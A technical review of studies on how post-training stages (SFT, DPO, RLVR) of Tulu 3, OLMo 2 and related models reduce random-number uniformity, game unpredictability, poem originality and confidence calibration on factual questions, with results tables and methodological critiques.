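Unlike most prompts, a request for a random number has a known correct distribution of answers. If a user asks for a random integer from 0 to 10, each of the eleven integers should come up with probability 1/11, so a checkpoint's error can be calculated from how often it gives each one, without judging the quality of its answers. Since no integer is better than another, a checkpoint can't have become less varied because it learned which answer is right.

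*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports random-number and guessing-game tests on the Llama 3.1 base models and the Tulu 3 checkpoints built on them (SFT, DPO and the full model after RLVR), at 8B and 70B. It also includes Llama-Instruct, Meta's own assistant built on the same base.

They measured distance from uniformity with the chi-square statistic:

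χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The sum runs over the eleven integers. With 1,500 draws, the expected count for each is 136.4. A perfectly uniform generator would still have an average χ² of about 10 by chance. A generator that gave 7 in 20% of draws and divided the rest evenly would have a χ² of about 216. For a given imbalance, χ² grows with the number of draws, so only samples of similar size are comparable.

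### Single numbers and sequences

In the first test, West and Potts asked each model for one integer at a time until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models were less uniform than Python's random number generator, and the post-trained models were worse than the base models by roughly a factor of ten or more. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7. Llama-Instruct, which gave 7 most of the time, was the least uniform, and Tulu SFT was the most uniform of the post-trained models. Every 70B model, including the base, was further from uniform than its 8B counterpart.

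In the second test, each model wrote ten random integers in a single answer. The χ² values were:

| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tulu SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu full | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

At 8B, the numbers become less uniform with every stage. At 70B, the ranking of the stages nearly reverses, and the full Tulu model has the lowest χ². Because χ² depends only on how often each integer appears, not on the sequence, this doesn't show that post-training made the 70B model more random.

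Ten independent draws from eleven integers contain about 6.8 different integers on average, so about three of the ten are repeats. A sequence with no repeats should occur about once in 650 attempts. In the experiment, the most common number of repeats was three for the Python generator and both base models, but zero for every post-trained model.

Avoiding repeats evens out the counts, because a sequence of ten different integers omits only one of the eleven. If a model always wrote ten different integers, choosing the omitted one at random, its expected χ² would fall from 10 to 1, and its counts would be more even than those of truly random integers. But its numbers would be easier to guess. After nine different integers, only two candidates remain for the tenth, so a guess would be right half the time instead of one time in eleven.

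The base models came closest to the number of repeats expected from true randomness, followed by SFT and then the other post-trained models. The DPO and full models and Llama-Instruct also tended to put particular integers at particular positions in the sequence, which the base and SFT models did much less. People also avoid repeats when they try to write random sequences. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found similar self-correction in five models. When they produced several biased coin flips in one answer, the totals varied less than they would by chance.

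### Games against an adversary that sees the probabilities

West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's next-token probabilities and played the move that beats the most likely one. A model that gives each move a probability of one third breaks even, and one that always plays rock loses every round.

In their version of hide-and-seek, the model picks a hiding place and the program searches the most likely one. The best a model can do is choose evenly. With seven places, it then escapes six times in seven, for a net score of 71.4. The net score in both games is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

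| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The share of losses in hide-and-seek is roughly the average probability of the model's favourite place. At 8B, it rises from 33% for the base model to 59% after SFT, 75% after DPO and 78% for the full model. Choosing uniformly would give 14%, so even the base model is far from random.

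In hide-and-seek, SFT causes the largest losses, 52.0 points at 8B and 44.8 at 70B, compared with 31.8 and 36.4 for DPO. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO causes larger losses (9.5 and 12.7 points) than SFT (3.8 and 6.3). RLVR has the smallest effect in three of the four columns. Its effect in rock-paper-scissors at 70B is a gain of 0.4 points, well within the sampling error of at least a point for 5,000 rounds. A small change is unsurprising at 70B, since the reinforcement-learning run barely moved the model from its DPO checkpoint.

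The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which was not consistently true of the base models. An opponent could therefore exploit how the post-trained models' moves depend on earlier rounds, as well as which moves they play most often.

### Poems judged by people

There is no known correct distribution of poems, so West and Potts used human judges for their last test. The judges read four-line poems from the base, Llama-Instruct and full Tulu models, all at 70B. For each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), West and Potts took five poems per model and had people compare pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. Each of the 12 contests had 60 comparisons.

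A base-model poem won each of the four contests for originality, while the two assistants split the pleasantness wins evenly. In overall preference, the full Tulu model won two contests and the other models won one each, but the base model's poems had a median rank of only 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

West and Potts suggest that training on people's preferences may push models towards pleasant writing. The link is indirect for Tulu 3, because GPT-4o, not people, rated the DPO answers. The contest included no poems from the SFT or DPO checkpoints, so the loss of originality could have happened at any stage. It also covered only four topics, which is too few to say much about poetry in general.

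### Prompt format and wording

West and Potts gave the base model a plain instruction, sometimes reworded to suit a model that only continues text. They gave the Tulu models the instruction in their chat template, sometimes with the first words of the reply already written. The difference between base and SFT therefore combines the effects of training and format. Comparisons among the Tulu checkpoints avoid this problem and still show a clear decline from SFT to DPO in the games.

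Two later studies compare tuned models with their base models. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability of each integer directly instead of sampling, and arranged the prompts so that the number had to come next in both the base and the tuned model. In all 15 pairs of models, the distribution was less uniform after tuning. For integers from 1 to 30, OLMo 2 7B's total variation distance from uniform rose from 0.063 to 0.520. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make them match. The prompts still differed in format, because the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models saw a chat template.

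Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, kept the prompt identical and changed only the weights. They took the difference between the OLMo 2 SFT and base weights and added a fraction α of it to the base:

θ(α) = θ(base) + α(θ(SFT) − θ(base))

The models had to draw from five stated distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split between two options. The mean distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model (α = 0), 0.317 for SFT (α = 1) and 0.410 at α = 1.25, which overshoots SFT. This is strong evidence that training changes the probabilities even when the format stays the same.

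Jang and colleagues also measured each OLMo 2 stage on the same five distributions. The distance was 0.236 for the base, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. As with Tulu 3, the changes were large at SFT and DPO and smaller at RLVR, which is useful confirmation because the base model is different. However, OLMo 2 uses the Tulu 3 recipe, so the agreement does not show that other recipes have the same effect. More training does not necessarily increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions of extra non-instruction tokens, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned model from the same base.

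The wording at the start of the reply also affects the distribution, mostly in base models. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) tested the 8B Tulu 3 and 7B OLMo 2 checkpoints on 15 random-choice tasks with 100 different openings to the reply, from "It is:" to "Beep boop! Computing... The answer is". The base models' distributions varied widely with the opening. For example, a base model asked for a random digit might favour 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After SFT, the opening made little difference, and DPO and RLVR then concentrated the probability further on numbers that were already likely.

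So a base model's distribution over random numbers depends on the prompt's wording, and West and Potts might have gotten better or worse base results with another wording. Samanta and colleagues also report that the SFT distribution closely resembles one of the base model's distributions. They picked the best match out of 100 after seeing the SFT results, so some resemblance is expected. Their finding that SFT removes the sensitivity to wording does not depend on that choice.

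### The preference for 7

The preference for 7 existed before post-training. The base models that West and Potts tested also answered 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin. Ansari found that 7 was the most likely answer for integers from 1 to 10 in 11 of 16 tests of base models and 28 of 33 tests of tuned ones.

People also favor 7. Ansari cites pooled surveys by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka in which 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit from 0 to 9 chose 7. A model that predicted human replies perfectly would therefore not give uniform answers. This complicates the use of random numbers to test predictor properties. A model that follows the instruction should choose uniformly, while a text predictor should match whatever usually follows such a request, which could be a person's choice or the output of a real random number generator. A moderate preference for 7 in a base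 model may therefore be good prediction. A model that gives 7 most of the time, like Llama-Instruct, is neither choosing uniformly nor predicting such text well.

Post-training can replace the base model's favourite number rather than amplify it. When asked for an integer from 1 to 30, Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 0.178 before tuning and 0.0004 afterwards, when it chose 15 almost every time. Tuned models also avoided multiples of 10, while base models did not. Ansari suggests that human habits in the post-training data could be responsible, but did not test this, saying the data are not public. However, the post-training data for OLMo 2, one of the models tested, are public, so researchers could search them for random-number requests and check the answers.

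### Raising the temperature

The post-trained 8B models still had a higher χ² than the base model after West and Potts raised the sampling temperature to flatten their distributions. In an appendix, they tested temperatures from 1.0 to 3.0 and, for each post-trained model, used the lowest one at which its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's.

The likely reason is that temperature acts on the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.999 and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to one, which leaves 7 with only about 9%. The rest goes to the other tokens. This greatly increases entropy, but almost none of those tokens are valid answers, which must be integers from 0 to 10.

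The control therefore shows that matching the entropy over all tokens does not restore uniformity. A stricter test would match the entropy over only the eleven integers, to show whether post-trained models are just too concentrated or also give different numbers the most probability. Ansari's results suggest both, because tuning often changed the most likely number.

### Random choice and forecasting

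*String Seed of Thought* (2025) calls this kind of task probabilistic instruction following, in which the model has to choose among given options so that its choices match a target distribution over many attempts. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that models struggle to draw from standard statistical distributions, in tests of eleven models including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

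Forecasting, unlike picking random numbers, doesn't require the model to vary its replies. A model could answer 7 every time it is asked for a random number and still have well-calibrated probabilities on factual questions. The random-number results show that post-training concentrates probability where there is no reason to prefer any answer, but they can't show whether it also makes the model overconfident about facts.

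A model can also describe a distribution accurately when it fails to sample from it. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on five distributions stated in the prompt. Its mean distance from the stated distribution was 0.52 when it drew one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution. The 0.03 is not very impressive, since the prompt had already given the distribution. Survey questions are a better test because the model has to estimate how people answered. On 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o's description was at a distance of 0.22 from the real American responses, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different simulated people.

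### Survey answers across the OLMo 2 7B stages

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared all four stages of OLMo 2 7B with human survey responses. A higher score means that the model's distribution over the answer options is closer to the human one. The score is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This makes sense for ordered answers, because confusing "a lot" with "some" is a smaller error than confusing it with "not at all".

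For example, suppose people's answers to a four-option question are distributed 0.25, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.15, and the model gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The cumulative probabilities differ by 0.35, 0.05 and 0.15 after the first three options, and these sum to a distance of 0.55. Dividing the distance by its maximum of 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 81.7%.

Kambhatla and colleagues obtained the model's distribution in several ways. In the "stated" rows below, the model wrote out the percentages, and in the "sampled" rows it answered the question five times at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts did not mention any demographic group.

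| Survey | Method | Base | SFT | DPO | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor | stated | 82.2 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Wellcome Global Monitor | sampled | 79.2 | 70.3 | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| OpinionQA | stated | 82.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| OpinionQA | sampled | 82.6 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 72.3 |
| World Values Survey | stated | 84.5 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| World Values Survey | sampled | 70.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 |

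The full model is further from people than the base, by either method, on the Wellcome survey of science and health and on OpinionQA, which covers American public opinion. With stated distributions, most of the loss comes at SFT. On the World Values Survey, the full model is closer to people than the base. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that the post-training data fit the global populations in that survey better, but the Wellcome survey is also global, with respondents in over 140 countries.

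A model can score badly because its answers vary too little, vary too much, or centre on the wrong option, so these scores do not measure spread directly. In the sampled rows, five answers can only give probabilities in steps of 0.2. The temperature of 0.7 also reduces variety at every stage.

The reported scores are also based on few questions. They come from a held-out tenth of the questions, which is only one or two for the Wellcome survey and about four for each of the others, although each question has separate human distributions for many demographic groups. The opposite result on the World Values Survey could therefore be due to the particular questions in the test set rather than to the survey as a whole.

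## Confidence and factual errors on the Tulu 3 checkpoints

Factual questions have right answers, so one can compare a checkpoint's confidence with its accuracy. On the 8B Tulu 3 checkpoints, high-confidence wrong answers become more common after every stage. It is less certain whether calibration also gets worse at every stage, because the only study covering all four checkpoints does not include their calibration error.

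One theory predicts that SFT leaves calibration roughly intact, but it makes no such prediction for DPO or RLVR.

### How training on tokens can calibrate whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues treat a language model as a classifier over meanings. The model's confidence c is the total probability of all responses that share its most likely meaning, called the top class. Training scores only tokens, not meanings, so it is not obvious why c should match accuracy.

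The first step links calibration to the loss. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence c. Multiply the probability of every response in the top class by exp(τ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The loss on each question becomes

new loss = old loss − τ × correct + log(1 − c + c × exp(τ))

where "correct" is 1 if the reference answer belongs to the top class and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − correct, which averages to confidence minus accuracy over the whole group. If the two differ, a small change in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, no value of τ lowers it, because the expression is convex in τ. A model is therefore calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its loss. With a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, for instance, the best τ is about −0.44, which brings the confidence down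 to 0.6.

The second step is the assumption that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. The third step asks when this particular improvement is easy. A model produces one token at a time, so it has to turn an adjustment to whole answers into adjustments to next-token probabilities. Let g be the probability, given the response so far, that the finished response will fall in the top class. The adjusted model multiplies the probability of each candidate token by

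(1 − g(after) + g(after) × exp(τ)) / (1 − g(before) + g(before) × exp(τ))

Suppose the top class is "Paris" and g is 0.7 before the first token. If the response begins with "Paris", g rises to 1 and the factor is 0.857. If it begins with "Lyon", g falls to 0 and the factor is 1.333. If it begins with "The", g stays at 0.7 and nothing changes yet. The network can make the correction with little extra computation if it has access to g throughout the response, including before the first token. The correction depends on how the network's own answers are likely to be distributed, not on which answer is right.

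The first step is a theorem. Nakkiran and colleagues proved only weaker versions of the other two, so they also tested the conclusion directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 14B, they trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model) to output the distribution of the model's own final answers to grade-school math problems from the question alone. Where the adapter came close, the base model was also well calibrated. The adapter did badly, and calibration was poor, when the model reasoned step by step before answering and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This is a good test because it needs no answer key, but it covers only one model family and one dataset.

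### Why the argument stops at SFT

The first step depends on the cross-entropy loss. SFT uses the same loss, so the argument also applies to it, at least for questions like those in the fine-tuning data.

DPO has a different optimum. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart. Answer A is right on 60% of them and answer B on the other 40%, and the model correctly gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the preference data always favour the right answer, A wins 60% of comparisons. DPO fits that 60% with σ(β × change in log odds), not with the probabilities themselves, so the log odds of A over B must rise by log(0.6/0.4)/β, which is 4.05 when β = 0.1. The odds then grow from 1.5 to about 86, which raises the model's confidence in A from a correct 0.6 to 0.99.

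Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has the same tendency. Suppose the model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time and the alternative is right 40% of the time. If the model gives the preferred answer with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Only a KL penalty or early stopping keeps the model from becoming fully confident in that answer.

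Neither example proves that a real model will end up miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues say only that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning but does not rule it out.

More than 650 evaluations covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5B to 72B parameters, using two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, even those with 1B parameters or fewer. Calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

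Step-by-step reasoning made models underconfident in some cases and overconfident in others. Base models became underconfident on math problems. The most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. A test of the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints could therefore find poor calibration caused by the reasoning format rather than by DPO or RLVR.

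Most of the instruction-tuned models had gone through several kinds of training, so these results cannot separate the effects of each stage. Comparing Mistral-7B with its SFT and DPO versions does separate those two stages, and DPO caused the decline there, but that sequence doesn't include reinforcement learning.

### High-confidence errors at each stage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested all four stages of the 8B Tulu 3 line on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 come from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and 9,758 from the trivia collection TriviaQA. Each checkpoint answered with its most probable token at every step. Huang and colleagues then took the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence:

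confidence = (p(1) × p(2) × … × p(T))^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. They counted right and wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The share of wrong answers in the fourth column below follows from their counts.

| Checkpoint | Right and ≥ 0.95 (% of questions) | Wrong and ≥ 0.95 | Wrong share of answers ≥ 0.95 | First-token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
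| Base | 6.49 | 63 | 4.2% | 3.625 |
| SFT | 13.25 | 258 | 8.0% | 2.818 |
| DPO | 21.29 | 621 | 11.6% | 2.150 |
| RLVR | 24.62 | 852 | 13.5% | 1.936 |

High-confidence errors increase 13.5-fold from the base model to the final one. SFT quadruples them, the largest relative increase, and DPO adds 363, the largest absolute increase.

The number of right answers with high confidence also rises almost fourfold, from about 1,450 in the base model to 5,480 in the final model. But a growing share of the net increase in high-confidence answers is wrong, about 11% at SFT, 17% at DPO and 24% at RLVR.

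The entropy of the first token also falls at every stage. Its exponential, the effective number of ways to begin an answer, drops from about 38 to 17 after SFT, 9 after DPO and 7 after RLVR. SFT accounts for nearly half of the fall in entropy, DPO for 40% and RLVR for 13%. As with random numbers, the last stage changes the probabilities least. Some of the fall may be only because the checkpoints learned to begin with the name the question asks for.

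Marking errors are unlikely to explain the increase. Two annotators checked 500 high-confidence errors from five other instruction-tuned models and agreed that 493 were real factual errors. The other seven were mostly unlisted nicknames or answers at the wrong level of detail, such as a town instead of a building.

### What a confidence of 0.95 means here

For a three-token answer, about the average length for the Tulu models, a geometric mean of 0.95 per token corresponds to a joint probability of 0.95³, or 0.86, not 0.95. A calibrated model could therefore be wrong on 14% of answers exactly at the threshold, slightly more than the 13.5% for the final checkpoint. The shares of wrong answers do not prove that any checkpoint is miscalibrated.

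The published figures make it fairly likely that the final checkpoint is miscalibrated. Most high-confidence answers are presumably above the threshold rather than at it. If the mean token probability is 0.98, the joint probability of three tokens is 0.94, and a calibrated model would be wrong about 6% of the time. The probability of other wordings of the same answer adds to the model's real confidence, which lowers the expected error rate further. For both the base and the final checkpoint to be calibrated, the final model's answers would have to cluster just above the threshold, which would be odd for a model with much lower entropy. The figures can't settle whether the final checkpoint is miscalibrated because they don't include the distribution of confidence within the high-confidence group.

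Calibration error also depends on the choice of confidence measure. If a model gives three-token answers with a joint probability of 0.5 and is right half the time, it is perfectly calibrated by that measure. But the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.79, which would make the model look overconfident by 29 percentage points.

A sampling test suggests that the difference matters in practice. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 errors with a nominal confidence of at least 0.95 from two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, and drew ten new answers to each question. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, agreement among the samples averaged 53% for Mistral and 58% for Qwen. If agreement is the share of samples that repeat the original answer, the models gave these errors little more than half of their probability on average.

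At a temperature of 0.7, agreement rose to 74% and 79%. Lowering the temperature makes asking the same question several times a less reliable way to find errors, because wrong answers look more stable than the model's own probabilities imply.

### Answer length and the Zephyr anomaly

Huang and colleagues also tested a Zephyr sequence, and there SFT seems to have the opposite effect:

| Checkpoint | Tokens per answer (right / wrong) | Right and ≥ 0.95 (% of questions) | Wrong and ≥ 0.95 | First-token entropy (nats) |
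|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 3.0 / 3.2 | 12.96 | 186 | 3.148 |
| SFT | 9.6 / 12.5 | 0.36 | 13 | 1.981 |
| DPO | 29.3 / 40.9 | 14.97 | 655 | 0.698 |

High-confidence errors and high-confidence correct answers both almost disappear after SFT. The SFT model answers in sentences, which can be worded in many ways, so function words such as "The" or "is" often have probabilities of only 0.70 to 0.85. This pulls the mean below the 0.95 threshold even if the words that state the fact have high probability. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model had 1,473 errors above it and the base model had 1,341.

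This affects the share of wrong answers less than it affects the count. The share is about 6% for the base model, 14% for SFT and 16% for DPO, although the SFT figure is based on only 93 answers.

The DPO model writes answers three times as long and still often passes the threshold, so length cannot be the whole explanation. DPO must have made the wording more predictable. For a 41-token answer, a mean token probability of 0.95 corresponds to a joint probability of only 12%, so this confidence score mostly measures how fixed the model's phrasing is.

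Huang and colleagues use first-token entropy as a check that does not depend on answer length. It works reasonably well for Tulu 3 because its answers are short and the first token usually begins the name. Zephyr answers in full sentences, which often start with "The", so its first-token entropy of 0.698 nats after DPO reflects how the sentence opens more than the model's factual knowledge.

The paper describes length as strictly controlled in the Tulu 3 line, at 3.2 ± 0.2 tokens. That is nearly true of the three post-trained checkpoints, but the base model's answers average only 2.5 to 2.6 tokens. For short names, extra length makes the 0.95 confidence threshold easier to pass. Most of the uncertainty is in the first token, so the confidence is roughly that token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the number of tokens. At 2.6 tokens, the first token needs a probability of 0.875 to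 reach the threshold. At 3.3 tokens, the average for wrong SFT answers, it needs only 0.844. Slightly longer answers could therefore explain part of the jump from 63 to 258 errors, but not the later increases, because length barely changes after SFT.

### Separating the chat template from the weights

The base and SFT models also differ in prompt format. To measure the effect of format, Huang and colleagues compared three conditions on three other model families. The base model got an instruction and two worked examples. The instruction-tuned model got the same instruction in its chat template and, in a separate run, a bare prompt with only the question and "A:". The last column shows how much of the increase over the base model remains with the bare prompt, calculated from their counts.

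| Model | Base | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare prompt | Increase that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

In Huang and colleagues' counts, the tuned models make 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as their base models even without the template, so the weights clearly matter. But removing the template eliminates about half of the increase in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen3 and 85% in Llama 3, so the counts don't support their conclusion that the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

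The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the weights either. The paper describes the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but the printed version lacks the base prompt's instruction and two examples. Without examples of short answers, a tuned model may write longer ones, and length affects the score. A cleaner design would also give the base model the bare prompt, so that each comparison changes only one thing.

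For Tulu 3, this problem mainly affects the comparison between the base and SFT checkpoints. The SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints share a chat template, so format cannot explain the increase from 258 errors to 852 after SFT. If the template raises confidence in Tulu 3 as it does in the other families, the increase from 63 to 258 from base to SFT is an upper estimate of the effect of SFT's weight changes.

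### Conflicting results in the same paper

*The Alignment Paradox* contains three sets of results for the Llama 3.1 8B base model that do not match. The accuracies in the middle column below are averages over the two datasets, weighted by number of questions.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Main results | Results by dataset | Stage comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, accuracy | 55.3% | 39.3% | not given |
| Base, right and ≥ 0.95 | 1,406 | 6,690 | about 1,445 |
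| Base, wrong and ≥ 0.95 | 38 | 23 | 63 |
| Meta's assistant, accuracy | 45.6% | 51.3% | not given |
| Meta's assistant, wrong and ≥ 0.95 | 596 | 672 | not given |

Accuracy falls by about 10 points after post-training in the main results but rises by 12 points in the results by dataset. The same reversal appears in other model families. Huang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which could come from different prompts or ways of extracting the answer.

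The interpretation of the additional high-confidence errors depends on whether post-training makes the model more or less accurate on these questions. If accuracy falls, some of them occur simply because the model makes more errors overall. If accuracy rises, they come from a smaller pool of wrong answers, so the shift towards high confidence is larger than it appears from the counts. There is no accuracy figure for the Tulu 3 stages, so we cannot tell which case applies.

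In all versions, high-confidence errors multiply after post-training, and ECE rises steeply between the Llama 3.1 base model and Meta's assistant, from 0.018 to 0.262 in the main results and from below 0.04 to above 0.33 on each dataset. Those ECE values use the geometric mean as confidence, with the bias described above. The base model's low values suggest that the bias need not be large, perhaps because the probability of alternative wordings offsets it. The size of the increase in high-confidence errors is less reliable. With 23 errors for the base model instead of 63, the Tulu 3 increase would be 37-fold instead of 13.5-fold.

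### Running DPO for longer

The difference between two released checkpoints includes everything that changed between them. Huang and colleagues also ran DPO themselves, on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 3,000 preference pairs, which isolates its effect better. The starting model made 1,615 high-confidence errors. After one pass through the data, the number depended on β, the price of moving away from the starting model:

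| β | High-confidence errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,595 | 0.370 |
| 0.10 | 1,630 | 0.377 |
| 0.05 | 1,701 | 0.389 |

A lower β gives more errors and worse calibration, as DPO theory predicts, but the effect of a short run is small. At β = 0.20, the model makes slightly fewer errors than at the start. Tulu 3 used about 90 times as many pairs and began from an SFT checkpoint, which could explain why its DPO stage added far more errors.

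More training on the same pairs had a larger effect. High-confidence errors rose to 2,409 after eight passes, then fell to 2,137 after ten, while accuracy dropped from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9% after the tenth. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss having no minimum. To test this, they trained a variant that caps the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. It ended with 1,480 high-confidence errors, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

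The capped run also shows why a count of high-confidence errors is a poor substitute for a calibration measure. Between the first and the tenth pass, its high-confidence errors fell from 1,591 to 1,480 and its accuracy didn't change, but its ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363. The model must have become more overconfident on answers below the threshold, which the count leaves out.

Huang and colleagues ran a shorter version of the experiment on the Tulu 3 models, where a second pass of DPO raised the number of factual errors from 102 to 132. Both counts are well below the 258 they found for the released SFT checkpoint, probably because the prompts were different, so in this kind of test a change of prompt can apparently affect the error count as much as a stage of training.

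### One model trained three ways on the same data

Each stage in the released sequences has its own data, so a difference between SFT and DPO could come from the data rather than the loss. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) removed most of this ambiguity in *Know When You're Wrong* by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples with SFT, DPO or GRPO. They trained each copy for 1,600 steps and tested it on seven tasks.

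For multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. For open questions, the model first answered and then responded to "Is this answer correct?" Confidence was then the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". Both scores are probabilities of a definite event, unlike a geometric mean.

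| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the confidence levels are too high or too low.

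SFT produced by far the best calibration. The abstract also says that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but only the drop in AUROC under DPO fits that claim. AUROC rose slightly under GRPO, and ECE improved under both methods. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence even though confidence remained extreme.

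Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, into ten equal groups from least to most confident. In the second-lowest group, the SFT model had an average confidence of 0.755 and was right 75.2% of the time. The GRPO and DPO models had an average confidence of 1.000 but were right only 72% and 76% of the time. Both models' probabilities had moved towards the ends of the scale, so they were overconfident on some answers and, on trivia questions, underconfident on others. In the fourth-lowest group of trivia answers, GRPO had an average confidence of 0.000 but was right 30% of the time.

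The experiment's design limits what it can show about Tulu 3 in two ways. First, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests whether each method corrects an overconfident model, not whether it damages a calibrated one. SFT corrected the overconfidence, and the other methods mostly did not. Second, the SFT data covered the tasks in the test and included examples of the question "Is this answer correct?" with the right reply. The Tulu 3 SFT data have a much broader purpose, so training on them may not calibrate the model on obscure trivia.

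The DPO pairs were also unusual because the rejected answers were random wrong labels, or empty strings for the math and trivia questions. A model can learn to prefer any answer to an empty string without learning which answers are true. Tulu 3 instead paired complete answers from different models, so its DPO stage could affect confidence differently.

### Recalibrating the DPO checkpoints

If DPO has distorted a model's confidence without destroying its knowledge, a little more training should be able to correct the confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* on four models, including the DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B. They used multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other letters. They took 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions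 from three datasets, and used a fourth, the science test ARC-Challenge, to check whether any correction carried over to new questions.

For OLMo 2 7B, the results were:

| Method | ECE, same datasets | ECE, new dataset | Accuracy, same datasets | Accuracy, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO checkpoint | 0.1555 | 0.1325 | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0665 | 0.1160 | 62.1% | 66.4% |
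| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.0544 | 0.0225 | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 0.0989 | 0.0781 | 85.1% | 71.0% |

An ECE of 0.1555 is large. If the checkpoint is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 78%, but it is right 62% of the time.

Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a single number, chosen to minimise ECE on held-out questions, and doesn't change which answer the model prefers. It reduced ECE by more than half on the familiar datasets but by only an eighth on the new one. The best temperature therefore differs between kinds of question, and a user cannot rely on a single value to correct this checkpoint on all of them.

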